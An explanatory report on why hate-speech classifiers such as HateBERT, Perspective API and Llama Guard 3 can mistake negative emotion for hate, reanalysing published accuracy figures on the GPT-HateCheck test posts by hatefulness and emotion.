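# Why hate-speech classifiers mistake emotion for hate, and how their accuracy varies with hatefulness and sentiment

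## Hate, sentiment and the tools that score them

A hate-speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a text attacks or demeans people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Social media companies and publishers use classifiers to screen more comments than human moderators could review, and researchers use them to measure online abuse. Hateful posts tend to express anger or disgust, but so do many posts that condemn hatred, and confusing the two is a recurring classifier error.

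Two invented posts show that hate and sentiment are separate properties. The first reads, "I'm furious. Those racists screamed at my neighbour again and nobody on the bus said a word." It is angry throughout but attacks nobody for their race. The second reads, "So lovely to have women on the committee, they always make the tea and keep us smiling!" Its tone is cheerful, yet it assigns the tea-making to women because they are women. A classifier that judged hate by mood would wrongly flag the first post and miss the second.

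### What the labels mean

In this report, hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it more narrowly, as abuse aimed either at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. Its protected characteristics include age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The committee post fits this report's definition more easily than *HateCheck*'s, because a patronising compliment demeans women but not everyone would call it abuse.

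Offensive language is rude, insulting or profane text, which may or may not be hate speech. Swearing at a printer, for example, is offensive but expresses no hatred of a group. Toxicity is a looser term. In its best-known definition, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, a comment is toxic if it is rude or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's toxicity scores, found researchers using those scores to answer questions about hate speech without acknowledging that toxicity and hate speech differ.

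Emotion means a particular feeling that a text expresses, such as anger, pride or fear. Sentiment covers only whether the text is favourable or unfavourable. Polarity is the sentiment label: positive, negative or neither.

Sentiment can mean the tone of a whole post or the writer's attitude to a person or group, and the two are often opposed. The bus post has a negative tone, but its writer supports the neighbour. "No Muslim deserves to die", an example from Röttger and colleagues, uses grim words to defend Muslims. Whether a post is hate speech depends on the writer's attitude to a group, but tone is easier to detect from individual words, so a classifier might rely on it instead.

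### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means "more likely hateful". Whoever runs the tool then picks a threshold, often 0.5, and flags every post that scores above it.

Suppose a test set holds 100 posts, 40 hateful and 60 not. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 30 of the hateful posts and 12 of the others. Its recall, the share of hateful posts it flags, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of non-hateful posts it flags, is 12 out of 60, or 20%. Its accuracy, the share of all posts it classifies correctly, is 78%, from 30 hateful posts correctly flagged and 48 non-hateful posts correctly left alone. If the threshold rises to 0.8 and the classifier flags only 20 hateful posts and 3 of the others, recall drops to 50% and the false positive rate to 5%. Accuracy only falls to 77%, because the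 classifier misses 10 more hateful posts but wrongly flags 9 fewer of the others.

Accuracy can also hide a difference between angry posts and other posts. At the threshold of 0.5, suppose that 20 of the 60 non-hateful posts are angry, and that 10 of the 12 false alarms fall on those 20. The false positive rate is then 50% for angry posts and 5% for the rest. This difference shows up only when posts are sorted by both hatefulness and anger, and accuracy is computed separately for each combination, or cell. Accuracy equals recall in a cell where every post is hateful, and 100% minus the false positive rate in a cell where none are.

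*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) breaks down the accuracy of four tools by hatefulness and emotion. One tool classified 91% of non-hateful posts correctly when the emotion was positive, but 32% when it was negative.

When hate is rare, accuracy also overstates how well a classifier detects it. In one of the datasets that Röttger and colleagues used for training, only 5.8% of the tweets are hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would be about 94% accurate.

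### Four tools

HateBERT is a retrained version of BERT, a general-purpose language model that Google trained to predict hidden words in English text. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) continued this training on almost 1.5 million Reddit messages from 2012 to 2015, all from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. Given "women are" followed by a blank, the original BERT predicted "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's top three predictions were all insults about intelligence. Only about 261,000 of the retraining messages contained a word from a list of strongly offensive terms.

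At that stage HateBERT could fill in blanks but could not classify posts. It first needed fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on posts that people had already labelled. Jin and colleagues tested a version fine-tuned on OffensEval, a collection of about 14,000 tweets labelled for offensive language, including plain profanity. (They name OffensEval but cite the paper behind AbusEval, which relabels the same tweets for abuse. Neither set of labels marks hate speech as such.) When such a model flags a furious but harmless post, it may therefore be correctly detecting rudeness, which someone then misreads as hate. Caselli and colleagues ran an OffensEval-trained HateBERT on tweets labelled for hate against migrants and women. It caught 77% of the hateful tweets, but 52% of the tweets it flagged were not hateful under those labels.

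Zhou, Sap and colleagues introduced ToxDect-roberta in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021). It is based on RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, and was trained on about 100,000 tweets. Zhou and colleagues wanted to stop toxicity detectors from reacting to swear words, mentions of minority groups and African American English. To correct for dialect, they had the language model GPT-3 translate tweets from African American English into English closer to white speakers' usage. If a tweet was labeled toxic but its translation came out as non-toxic, they changed the label. They did not set out to correct for emotion, so there is no particular reason to expect ToxDect-roberta to handle angry posts better than similar classifiers.

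Perspective API is a web service that Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. A user sends it a short text and receives up to six scores between 0 and 1: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw defines an identity attack as a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity, which is much closer to hate speech than toxicity is. Jin and colleagues compared these two scores on the same posts. Accuracy was 75% with the toxicity score and 88% with the identity-attack score for posts about black people, and 65% and 73% for posts about women. The two scores differed most on harmless profanity, reclaimed slurs and insults aimed at individuals, all of which can be toxic in Jigsaw's sense without being hateful.

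According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. No real forum resembles that dataset, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that a post is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also found that the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, even though the published definition also requires a likely effect on the discussion. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers, so any Perspective result needs a date. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

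Llama Guard 3 is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3, fine-tuned to check text against a list of safety categories. It answers in words, beginning with "safe" or "unsafe", so Jin and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to that first word as a score and set the threshold at 0.5. They used only its hate category, because the others cover matters such as elections and intellectual property. They tested a small version with about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a larger one with 8 billion, which needed 30 gigabytes of graphics memory.

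Almost all scores from Llama Guard 3 and ToxDect-roberta are very close to 0 or 1, while those from HateBERT and Perspective are spread more evenly. A moderator who finds too many false alarms can raise the threshold on Perspective and expect fewer, though recall will also drop somewhat. Moving the threshold on Llama Guard 3 or ToxDect-roberta changes little, since few posts score in the middle.

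### Shortcuts

If these tools treat anger as a sign of hate, they learned to do so from examples rather than being programmed to. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut. The tool relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't define it, so it makes mistakes on text where the two don't occur together.

Some shortcuts are accidents of data collection. Jin and colleagues describe a dataset in which innocent words such as "football" and "commentator" were closely tied to the hateful label because the posts had been gathered so narrowly. Other shortcuts do more damage. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw found in its own early checks that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity.

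A classifier would learn a sentiment shortcut in the same way. If nearly all the hateful posts in a training set are hostile in tone and most of the harmless ones are not, the rule "hostile means hateful" works well on that set. It also works well on a test set drawn from the same source, so ordinary testing will not expose the shortcut. Röttger and colleagues make this point about simple decision rules in general, and it was one of their reasons for writing test posts by hand.

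When a classifier flags an angry but harmless post as hateful, the anger may not be the cause. The post may also mention a minority group, contain a swear word or repeat a slur to condemn it, and any of these could have triggered the flag.

### Two sets of test posts

HateCheck is a set of functional tests, which are short posts that each check one specific ability. To choose the abilities, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems penalise people who quote hateful remarks to condemn them. The team kept 29 of 59 candidate abilities and dropped those for which people do not agree on the right answer, such as humour.

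Eighteen of the tests contain hate, such as threats, slurs, rhetorical questions and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless posts that resemble hate: reclaimed slurs, negated hate, counter-speech (replies that condemn hate), and abuse of targets without legal protection, such as cauliflower. Most posts come from templates. For example, "I hate [IDENTITY]" becomes seven posts, one each for women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The full set had 3,901 posts, averaging nine words each. Five trained annotators labelled every post. If fewer than four of them gave a post its intended label, the team removed it and all other posts from the same template. That left 3,728 posts, of which 69% are hateful.

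Some harmless posts are better than others for testing whether a classifier mistakes sentiment for hate. A classifier that responds only to tone would label both "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants" correctly, so that pair can't reveal the mistake. Negated hate and counter-speech are more informative because they keep the hostile wording but aren't hateful. The cauliflower post is more informative still because it is negative but mentions no group.

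Template sentences are stiff, and real hatred of immigrants has different themes from real hatred of disabled people. So Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write new posts for 24 of the 29 tests, leaving out the tests of misspellings. They asked for 40 posts per test and group. GPT-3.5 did not always follow instructions, so they filtered the posts with a second model that checks whether a statement follows from a text. For negated hate, the filter checked that the post contained a negation, then deleted the negating words and checked whether the rest was hateful. "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered" failed because it contains no negation. The filter cut 5,874 candidates to 4,731.

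The resulting posts are more varied than HateCheck's, and the hateful ones often contain no slur or swear word. Their labels are less reliable, because each label comes from the prompt used to generate the post, and human annotators checked only the posts about trans people and those aimed at no protected group. In that sample, 93% of the posts that passed the filter matched their intended label. One clear mismatch is "All heterosexuals should be eradicated from society", which is labeled non-hateful as abuse of an unprotected group, although HateCheck's own list of protected characteristics includes sexual orientation. An error rate of about 7% has little effect on an average over thousands of posts, but it could distort a cell that holds only a handful.

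The prompts also link a post's tone to its label. The prompt for one hateful test specifies "strong negative emotions" against a group, and one harmless test consists of positive statements about a group. No prompt specifies hate in a friendly tone. GPT-HateCheck therefore contains many angry but harmless posts and almost no posts like the committee post.

### Sorting the emotions

GPT-HateCheck came without emotion labels. Jin and colleagues added them for *Disentangling Hate*, using a scheme from Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*. GoEmotions is a set of 58,009 Reddit comments. At least three raters read each comment and ticked every emotion they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed, from a list of 27, or else "neutral". They did not always agree. Alon and Ko (2021), in *GoEmotions*, a Google blog post that shares the dataset's name, count 12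 positive emotions, 11 negative and 4 ambiguous:

| Group | Emotions |
|---|---|
| Positive | admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief |
| Negative | anger, annoyance, disappointment, disapproval, disgust, embarrassment, fear, grief, nervousness, remorse, sadness |
| Ambiguous | confusion, curiosity, realization, surprise |

Demszky and colleagues fixed these groups in advance, then checked them against the ratings. Emotions from the same group did tend to occur together, and the ambiguous ones were closer to the positive group. The negative group is broad. Besides grief and disgust, it includes disapproval, which the raters' instructions define as an unfavourable opinion and which is hardly a feeling, so almost any criticism will count as negative.

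Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o, not human raters, to assign each GPT-HateCheck post one emotion or none. They prompted it for the main emotion "towards" the group in question, which is a matter of attitude. Yet they interpreted the negative labels on harmless posts as including disapproval of hate and sadness about it, which are matters of tone. For a post such as "It is wrong to discriminate against Muslims", a model that followed the prompt literally should choose something like caring, whereas one that went by tone would choose disapproval. The polarity labels probably mix attitude and tone.

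The "ambiguous" group seems to contain posts in which GPT-4o found no emotion, rather than posts in which it found surprise or confusion. GPT-4o found an emotion in 4,313 of 4,438 posts, which leaves 125 without one. In the breakdown by polarity, the positive and negative groups together also hold 4,313 posts, and the ambiguous group holds the other 125.

### The tools in late 2026

Perspective API, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, will end service on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February. It says advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and that it is moving on to other problems. Jigsaw offers no help with migration, though it notes that Perspective has inspired other tools.

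Once Perspective closes, researchers will not be able to run it on new posts or repeat old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but these show only how it rated those texts.

Anyone with a copy of HateBERT or ToxDect-roberta can still run it, because their makers released the models. Meta also lets users download Llama Guard. In April 2025 it released Llama Guard 4, which checks images as well as text, but *Disentangling Hate* reports results for version 3.

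## Accuracy by hatefulness and emotion on GPT-HateCheck

Jin and colleagues published their breakdown in October 2024, so it describes the tools as they were that year. It covers five models: HateBERT, ToxDect-roberta, Perspective's identity-attack score, and the small and large versions of Llama Guard 3 (1B and 8B).

### Labelling the emotions

GPT-4o was told to act as a trained human rater and pick each post's main emotion towards the group in question from the names of the 27 emotions, without definitions or examples. Demszky and colleagues gave the people who labelled GoEmotions both definitions and sample texts, and 17% of the comments ended up with more than one emotion. GPT-4o could report only one emotion per post, even for a post that expressed at least two by defending immigrants and raging at their critics.

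Jin and colleagues concede that GPT-4o's labels are imperfect and that experts would produce more reliable ones. They report no comparison with human labels. The polarity of a label is probably safer than the exact emotion. When Demszky and colleagues trained a classifier on their own human labels, it reached an F1 score of 0.46 on the separate emotions and 0.69 on the broad sentiment groups. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.)

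The results exclude the 133 GPT-HateCheck posts that mention no protected group, such as complaints about Mondays or insults to a pencil, because GPT-4o could not name an emotion towards a group that wasn't there. These posts would have been useful because if a classifier flagged an angry post about a pencil, an identity word could not be the cause.

The posts about the seven protected groups add up to 4,595, but the emotion results cover only 4,438, a second gap with no stated explanation. The missing 157 posts can't overturn the main finding. Even if all of them were harmless posts with a negative emotion and HateBERT classified every one correctly, its accuracy on such posts would rise only from 32% to 48%.

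### Results for the six cells

Each entry below gives a model's accuracy in one cell, followed by a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Label and emotion | Posts | HateBERT | ToxDect-roberta | Perspective | Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful, positive | 811 | 91% (89–93) | 85% (82–87) | 95% (93–96) | 94% (92–95) | 98% (97–99) |
| Not hateful, negative | 523 | 32% (28–36) | 48% (44–52) | 83% (80–86) | 85% (82–88) | 94% (92–96) |
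| Not hateful, ambiguous | 121 | 74% (66–81) | 69% (60–77) | 75% (67–82) | 81% (73–87) | 78% (69–84) |
| Hateful, negative | 2,976 | 77% (75–78) | 58% (56–60) | 79% (78–80) | 87% (86–88) | 92% (91–93) |
| Hateful, ambiguous | 4 | 25% (5–70) | 25% (5–70) | 50% (15–85) | 50% (15–85) | 50% (15–85) |
| Hateful, positive | 3 | 0% (0–56) | 0% (0–56) | 0% (0–56) | 0% (0–56) | 0% (0–56) |

Jin and colleagues give the accuracies and counts but no margins of error. The intervals in brackets come from applying Wilson's formula, which works even for very small groups, to those figures. The formula assumes that each post is an independent draw, but GPT-3.5 wrote the posts in batches and repeated itself. For example, 11 posts include the idea that immigrants "should not be denied the right" to something. The intervals are therefore somewhat too narrow.

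Jin and colleagues conclude that hate-speech detectors confuse hatefulness with the polarity of emotion. They worry that moderation tools will silence vulnerable people who express anger or sadness about hate. The peer-reviewed version, *What the #?*!* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2025), repeats the conclusion.

All five models make more mistakes on harmless posts when the emotion is negative than when it is positive, but the size of the drop in accuracy varies widely. Accuracy falls by 59 points for HateBERT, 37 for ToxDect-roberta, 12 for Perspective, 9 for the small version of Llama Guard 3, and 4 for the large (8B) version. The 8B model flags 6% of harmless negative posts and 2% of harmless positive ones. Even this 4-point drop is probably real, since its margin of error is about 2 points either way.

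Jin and colleagues write that accuracy on harmless negative posts "degrades drastically", especially for HateBERT and ToxDect-roberta. That description is fair for those two models. HateBERT wrongly flags about 460 harmless posts, and about 356 of them are negative, although negative posts make up only 36% of the harmless ones. The description is too strong for Llama Guard 3 8B, which is slightly more accurate on harmless negative posts (94%) than on hateful negative ones (92%).

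### Separating hateful from harmless negative posts

A classifier that judged posts by polarity alone would flag negative posts equally often whether they were hateful or harmless, so the difference between those two rates measures how much a classifier has learned beyond polarity. The table's last two columns cover all 4,438 posts. "Overall accuracy" weights each cell by its number of posts, while "balanced accuracy" averages a model's accuracy on hateful posts and its accuracy on harmless ones.

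| Model or rule | Hateful negative posts flagged | Harmless negative posts flagged | Difference (points) | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 77% | 68% | 9 | 74% | 73% |
| ToxDect-roberta | 58% | 52% | 6 | 62% | 64% |
| Perspective | 79% | 17% | 62 | 82% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 87% | 15% | 72 | 88% | 88% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 92% | 6% | 86 | 93% | 93% |
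| Flag every negative post | 100% | 100% | 0 | 88% | 82% |
| Flag every post | 100% | 100% | 0 | 67% | 50% |

HateBERT barely separates hateful negative posts from non-hateful ones. Its 9-point difference has a margin of about 4 points either way, so the difference is real but too small to be much use to a moderator. Of all the negative posts in the set, 85% are hateful, compared with 87% of those HateBERT flags, so a flag hardly changes the odds that a post is hateful. Among the negative posts flagged by Perspective and Llama Guard 3 8B, 96% and 99% are hateful, respectively.

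ToxDect-roberta does even worse on this measure, with a 6-point difference that could plausibly be as small as 1 point. But it flags only a little over half of the negative posts of either kind, so "negative means hateful" describes its behavior poorly. Its decisions on negative posts are close to chance, at least when averaged over all seven groups.

The other three models clearly use more than polarity. They also had a fairer task, since their scores are specifically for hate or attacks on identity, while HateBERT and ToxDect-roberta were trained to detect offensive or toxic language. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap between the models comes from better language understanding and how much from a better-matched definition.

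HateBERT's threshold may also matter, because its scores are spread fairly evenly. Jin and colleagues report accuracy by emotion at only one threshold, so it is unclear whether HateBERT ranks hateful negative posts much above harmless ones.

### How far polarity alone would get

A rule that flags every negative post would classify 3,908 of the 4,438 posts correctly, or 88%. It would flag 2,976 hateful posts and pass 932 harmless ones, of which 811 have a positive emotion and 121 are in the ambiguous group. This rule is more accurate than HateBERT, ToxDect-roberta and Perspective, and about as accurate as Llama Guard 3 1B. ToxDect-roberta's accuracy of 62% is also lower than the 67% that flagging every post would achieve.

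Much of the rule's success comes from the test set, where two-thirds of the posts are hateful and nearly all of those are negative. On balanced accuracy, which weights hateful and harmless posts equally, the rule drops to 82%. Perspective then scores slightly higher than the rule, and Llama Guard 3 1B scores much higher. On a forum where hate is rare, the rule would mostly produce false alarms, since it flags 36% of the harmless posts in this set.

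The rule also relies on GPT-4o's answers about the emotion towards the group, and detecting hate is mostly a matter of working out whether a writer despises a group. A rule based on the general tone of each post might do much worse, so the 88% doesn't measure how well a mood detector would do. It does show that a classifier can have high overall accuracy on GPT-HateCheck while flagging every harmless post that has a negative emotion. A developer who knew only that Perspective scored 82% and the rule 88% would choose the rule, which is the worse choice for almost any real forum.

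For the best models, wrong labels become the bigger obstacle. Llama Guard 3 8B agrees with GPT-HateCheck's labels 93% of the time, about as often as human annotators did when Jin and colleagues checked a sample of the posts. All three annotators gave the same hateful or non-hateful label to 72% of those posts. If a future model scored 95%, it would be hard to tell whether it classified the posts more accurately or matched more of the wrong labels.

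### What the harmless negative posts contain

The 523 harmless negative posts differ from the 811 harmless positive ones in more than emotion. GPT-HateCheck has seven tests made up of harmless posts about protected groups. One is for positive statements and another is for neutral facts. A third consists of reclaimed slurs, and the filter rejected any post in it with a negative sentiment. A fourth is for innocent words that resemble slurs, and its posts need not express any feeling about the group.

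Most of the harmless negative posts almost certainly come from the three remaining tests: negated hate, counter-speech that quotes a hateful remark, and counter-speech that refers to one directly. Many of the harmless positive posts are like "Trans individuals are courageous and inspiring", while a typical harmless negative post would be "Statements like 'transgender people are freaks' are completely unacceptable."

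A model that flagged anger as hate would do well on the first sentence and badly on the second. So would one that flagged the word "freaks" even in quotation marks, or one that failed to account for "not" in a negated sentence. Röttger and colleagues had already found that several classifiers misclassify most negated hate and counter-speech. The drop from 91% to 32% is therefore strong evidence that HateBERT mishandles these posts, but much weaker evidence that their emotion is the reason.

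In a later talk, *Disentangling Biases in LLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Jin acknowledged that confounding factors remain even in such controlled experiments, and recommended concentrating on particular combinations of group and test instead of aiming for broad coverage. Comparing cases within one test would help. If HateBERT flagged furious counter-speech far more often than calm counter-speech that quoted the same insults, emotion would be the more likely cause. Jin and colleagues chart which emotions occur in which tests, but do not give accuracies for each combination of test and emotion.

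The negative cell could also contain mislabelled posts. If GPT-3.5 was asked for counter-speech but produced a hateful post, the post would keep its non-hateful label and GPT-4o would label its emotion negative. A model that correctly flagged the post would be marked wrong. Such posts are probably too rare to matter for HateBERT, because Llama Guard 3 8B classified 94% of the cell as harmless. They could account for many of the roughly 31 posts that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged.

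### Accuracy for individual emotions

Jin and colleagues also give each model's accuracy for the 13 emotions that GPT-4o assigned to at least ten posts.

| Emotion | Posts | HateBERT | ToxDect-roberta | Perspective | Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 636 | 91% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Approval | 63 | 89% | 83% | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| Love | 45 | 89% | 87% | 93% | 82% | 98% |
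| Pride | 35 | 94% | 86% | 94% | 91% | 97% |
| Caring | 14 | 79% | 86% | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Optimism | 11 | 82% | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Disgust | 1,478 | 78% | 66% | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Disapproval | 1,067 | 60% | 35% | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| Anger | 697 | 75% | 70% | 80% | 91% | 95% |
| Fear | 113 | 58% | 56% | 66% | 82% | 82% |
| Sadness | 55 | 46% | 38% | 91% | 76% | 95% |
| Annoyance | 47 | 51% | 34% | 55% | 60% | 77% |
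| Disappointment | 39 | 44% | 64% | 92% | 82% | 97% |

Admiration makes up more than three-quarters of the positive posts, so the "positive" results are largely for praise. Hateful posts are mostly labelled with disgust, disapproval, anger or fear, while harmless posts have a much wider range of emotions.

Annoyance has the lowest accuracy for every model except HateBERT. But only 47 posts have this label, so Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy of 77% could plausibly be anything from 63% to 86%. The label is also not very reliable. Demszky and colleagues found that their human raters agreed relatively little on annoyance, even though it was one of the more common emotions, and that ratings of annoyance and anger tended to go together.

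The emotions are also tied to particular groups. Among the harmless posts, love stands out in those about gay people, pride and approval in those about trans people, and sadness in those about black people. Sadness "towards" black people is an odd label for a harmless post unless the sadness is about racism. This is another sign that GPT-4o's labels mix attitude with tone. A model's score for sadness may also partly reflect how it handles posts about black people.

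Each row of the table combines hateful and harmless posts, so low accuracy on an emotion can come from false alarms or from missed hate. Disapproval is the most important case, with 1,067 posts. ToxDect-roberta is wrong on about 694 of them. It raises about 272 false alarms on all harmless negative posts combined, so at least 422 of the 694 errors are hateful posts that it missed. The same subtraction gives at least 220 missed posts among Perspective's 309 errors and at least 118 among Llama Guard 3 8B's 149. The result is less clear for HateBERT, with at least 71 missed posts among 427 errors.

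These misses make sense because, as Jin and colleagues note, implicit derogation (contempt without obscene language) often comes across as disapproval. When they first built GPT-HateCheck, they found that HateBERT overlooked posts such as "Do gays not see that their relationships are unnatural?", which contains no slur or swear word. On 10 of the 13 hateful tests, HateBERT was less accurate on GPT-3.5's posts than on the blunter originals in HateCheck.

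### Hateful posts that the models miss

For all five models, missed hateful posts outnumber false alarms, partly because the dataset has twice as many hateful posts as harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 8B misses about 243 hateful posts and wrongly flags about 74 harmless ones. Perspective misses about 630 and wrongly flags about 160. Even HateBERT, which wrongly flags harmless negative posts more often than the other four models, misses about 690 hateful posts and wrongly flags 460 harmless ones.

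Treating negative emotion as hate cannot explain why these models miss hateful posts. A classifier that labeled all negative posts and no others as hateful would have caught all but seven of the 2,983 hateful posts. The misses must therefore depend on something that differs among posts of the same polarity.

Accuracy on hateful posts also varies with the group under attack. ToxDect-roberta caught 97% of the hateful posts about Muslims and 96% of those about black people, but only 25% of those about women and 23% of those about disabled people, though nearly all of these posts are negative. Perspective caught 97% of the hateful posts about black people and 55% of those about disabled people. Llama Guard 3 8B had a smaller gap, and its lowest figure was 79%, for posts about immigrants. Jin and colleagues suspect that ToxDect-roberta's training data contained too little about some of the groups.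 When they swapped the group's name in otherwise identical posts, those about women and disabled people again got lower scores. The models also did worse on posts with milder stereotypes.

ToxDect-roberta's 58% on hateful negative posts is thus an average of near-perfect detection for two groups and near-total failure for others. The coin-toss behaviour described above may also depend on which group a post mentions. The overall rates would be similar if the model flagged most negative posts about Muslims and few about disabled people, whether or not the posts were hateful. Jin and colleagues do not break down the harmless negative posts by group, so their results do not show whether this happens.

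### Posts with no detected emotion

The 125 "ambiguous" posts matter more than one would expect from so few. They are apparently the posts in which GPT-4o found no emotion, since the prompt allowed the answer "None". Jin and colleagues coded positive emotions as 1, negative as −1 and ambiguous as 0, and probably coded posts without an emotion as 0 too.

All but four of these posts are harmless. Many probably come from the test that asked for neutral factual statements, such as a definition of gender dysphoria. Others may come from the test of words that merely resemble slurs. For that test, GPT-3.5 wrote "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!", which expresses no emotion towards trans people because it isn't about them. GPT-3.5 did poorly on both tests, and the filter removed an unusually large share of what it wrote for them.

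If negative emotion were the main source of false alarms, neutral posts should cause fewer of them than angry ones. This holds for HateBERT and ToxDect-roberta. On harmless posts without a detected emotion, both are more accurate than on negative harmless posts and less accurate than on positive ones.

Llama Guard 3 8B shows the reverse. It flags about 27 of the 121 harmless posts without an emotion (22%), compared with 6% of the harmless negative posts. This 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Those 27 posts make up more than a third of the model's false alarms. Among the four large cells, Perspective and Llama Guard 3 1B are also least accurate on harmless posts without an emotion, but the gap between their accuracy on these posts and on harmless negative posts is small enough to be due to chance.

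Among the cells with many posts, the strongest model in the experiment is least accurate on one where the posts express no emotion, so it can't be mistaking emotion for hate there. The mere mention of a group, or a word that can also be a slur, is a more likely trigger. Some posts may also be wrongly labelled. One annotator could read "Trans people are more likely to suffer from mental illness" as a fact and another as a slight, and Jin and colleagues' instructions to annotators used a nearly identical sentence as an example of posts that are not hateful to most people but might upset some.

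### The nearly empty cells

GPT-HateCheck can hardly test whether a model misses hateful posts because they sound friendly. Only three hateful posts have a positive emotion, and another four have no detected emotion. All five models missed all three positive posts, but this is weak evidence, because a model that catches half of such posts would still miss all three one time in eight. Jin and colleagues nevertheless say in a footnote that they observe "a similar trend" in these two groups, though they note how few cases there are.

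The three posts may not be hateful. About 7% of the labels in the human-checked sample were wrong, so GPT-3.5 could easily have written a few kind posts when it was supposed to write hateful ones. Every model would then score 0% on these posts for correctly classifying them as not hateful.

These cells are so small partly because GPT-4o was asked about the emotion towards the target group rather than the tone of the text. For a cheerful joke about deporting immigrants, a rater asked about tone might choose amusement, but one asked about the emotion towards immigrants should choose something like disgust or disapproval. Hate speech almost by definition expresses hostility or contempt for a group, so nearly all of it will be labelled negative when the label is based on attitude, even if it sounds positive. Patronising praise could still count as positive, but GPT-3.5 was never asked to write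 hate in that form.

In an appendix, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same emotion question about 1,200 real posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites, 200 about each of six groups. GPT-4o detected an emotion in 705 of them (59%), compared with 97% on GPT-HateCheck. Disgust (285 posts) and disapproval (216) were again the most common. Approval accounted for 81 posts, about 11% of those with an emotion, compared with under 2% on GPT-HateCheck.

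The appendix does not report how accurately the five models classified these posts, or how many of the approving ones were hateful. If the sample is representative, about four in ten real posts have no detected emotion, compared with less than 3% of posts in GPT-HateCheck.

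## How closely hate and negative sentiment go together in training data

Whether a classifier learns to treat negative sentiment as a sign of hate depends partly on the non-hateful posts in its training data. Negativity is an excellent clue to hate if those posts are friendly chat, but nearly useless if they are full of insults and complaints.

### Hateful and offensive tweets

*HierSentNet* (Alve, Naznin and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) tested whether sentiment scores help a classifier find hate. Its main dataset was 24,783 tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, with separate labels for hateful tweets and tweets that are offensive but not hateful. The study measured sentiment with VADER, a program that scores a text's tone using a word list and a few rules.

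| Label | Tweets | Mean sentiment (−1 to 1) | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,430 | −0.35 | 66.8% |
| Offensive | 19,190 | −0.29 | 65.1% |
| Neither | 4,163 | +0.09 | 24.9% |

Hateful and offensive tweets in this dataset are almost equally negative, and offensive ones are 13 times as common, so negativity is a poor guide to hate. By these figures, about 6.6% of negative tweets are hateful, compared with 4.6% of the rest. Negativity is a better sign of abuse in general, since 93% of negative tweets are hateful or offensive, compared with 70% of the rest.

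VADER rated only two-thirds of the hateful tweets as negative, while GPT-4o gave nearly every hateful post in GPT-HateCheck a negative emotion. This is probably because VADER scores a text's tone rather than the attitude it expresses toward a group.

Alve and colleagues built 24 versions of a classifier to see what difference the sentiment scores made. They used two simple learning methods, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both add up weights for words and short strings of characters. They set up each method to classify tweets in three ways: choosing among the three labels in one step, first separating offensive tweets from all others, and first separating abusive tweets (hateful or offensive) from harmless ones. They trained each of these six combinations with and without VADER scores, and with and without class weighting, which makes mistakes on rare labels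 count for more.

They compared the versions by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. A program that called every tweet offensive would be 77% accurate on this dataset, but its F1 would be 87% for offensive tweets and zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 would be 29%. The single-step logistic regression with class weighting had F1 scores of 44% for hateful tweets, 93% for offensive ones and 86% for the rest, for a macro-F1 of 74.5%.

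Adding VADER sentiment scores made almost no difference. Among the versions with class weighting, macro-F1 fell by 0 to 0.6 points, and no version became significantly better or worse at finding hate. Without class weighting, the only significant change was a gain of 0.4 points for one version. Class weighting raised macro-F1 by 2.0 to 3.5 points, while separating offensive tweets first lowered it by 1 to 2 points. The classifier's biggest problem was that it labeled 40% of hateful tweets as offensive, and sentiment scores can't help with that because hateful and offensive tweets have nearly the same tone.

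The results were similar on HateXplain, a set of 19,229 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab in which hate is much more common. Adding VADER scores raised macro-F1 by nearly 2 points in one version with class weighting and by less in most others, but Alve and colleagues tested on only one split of that data.

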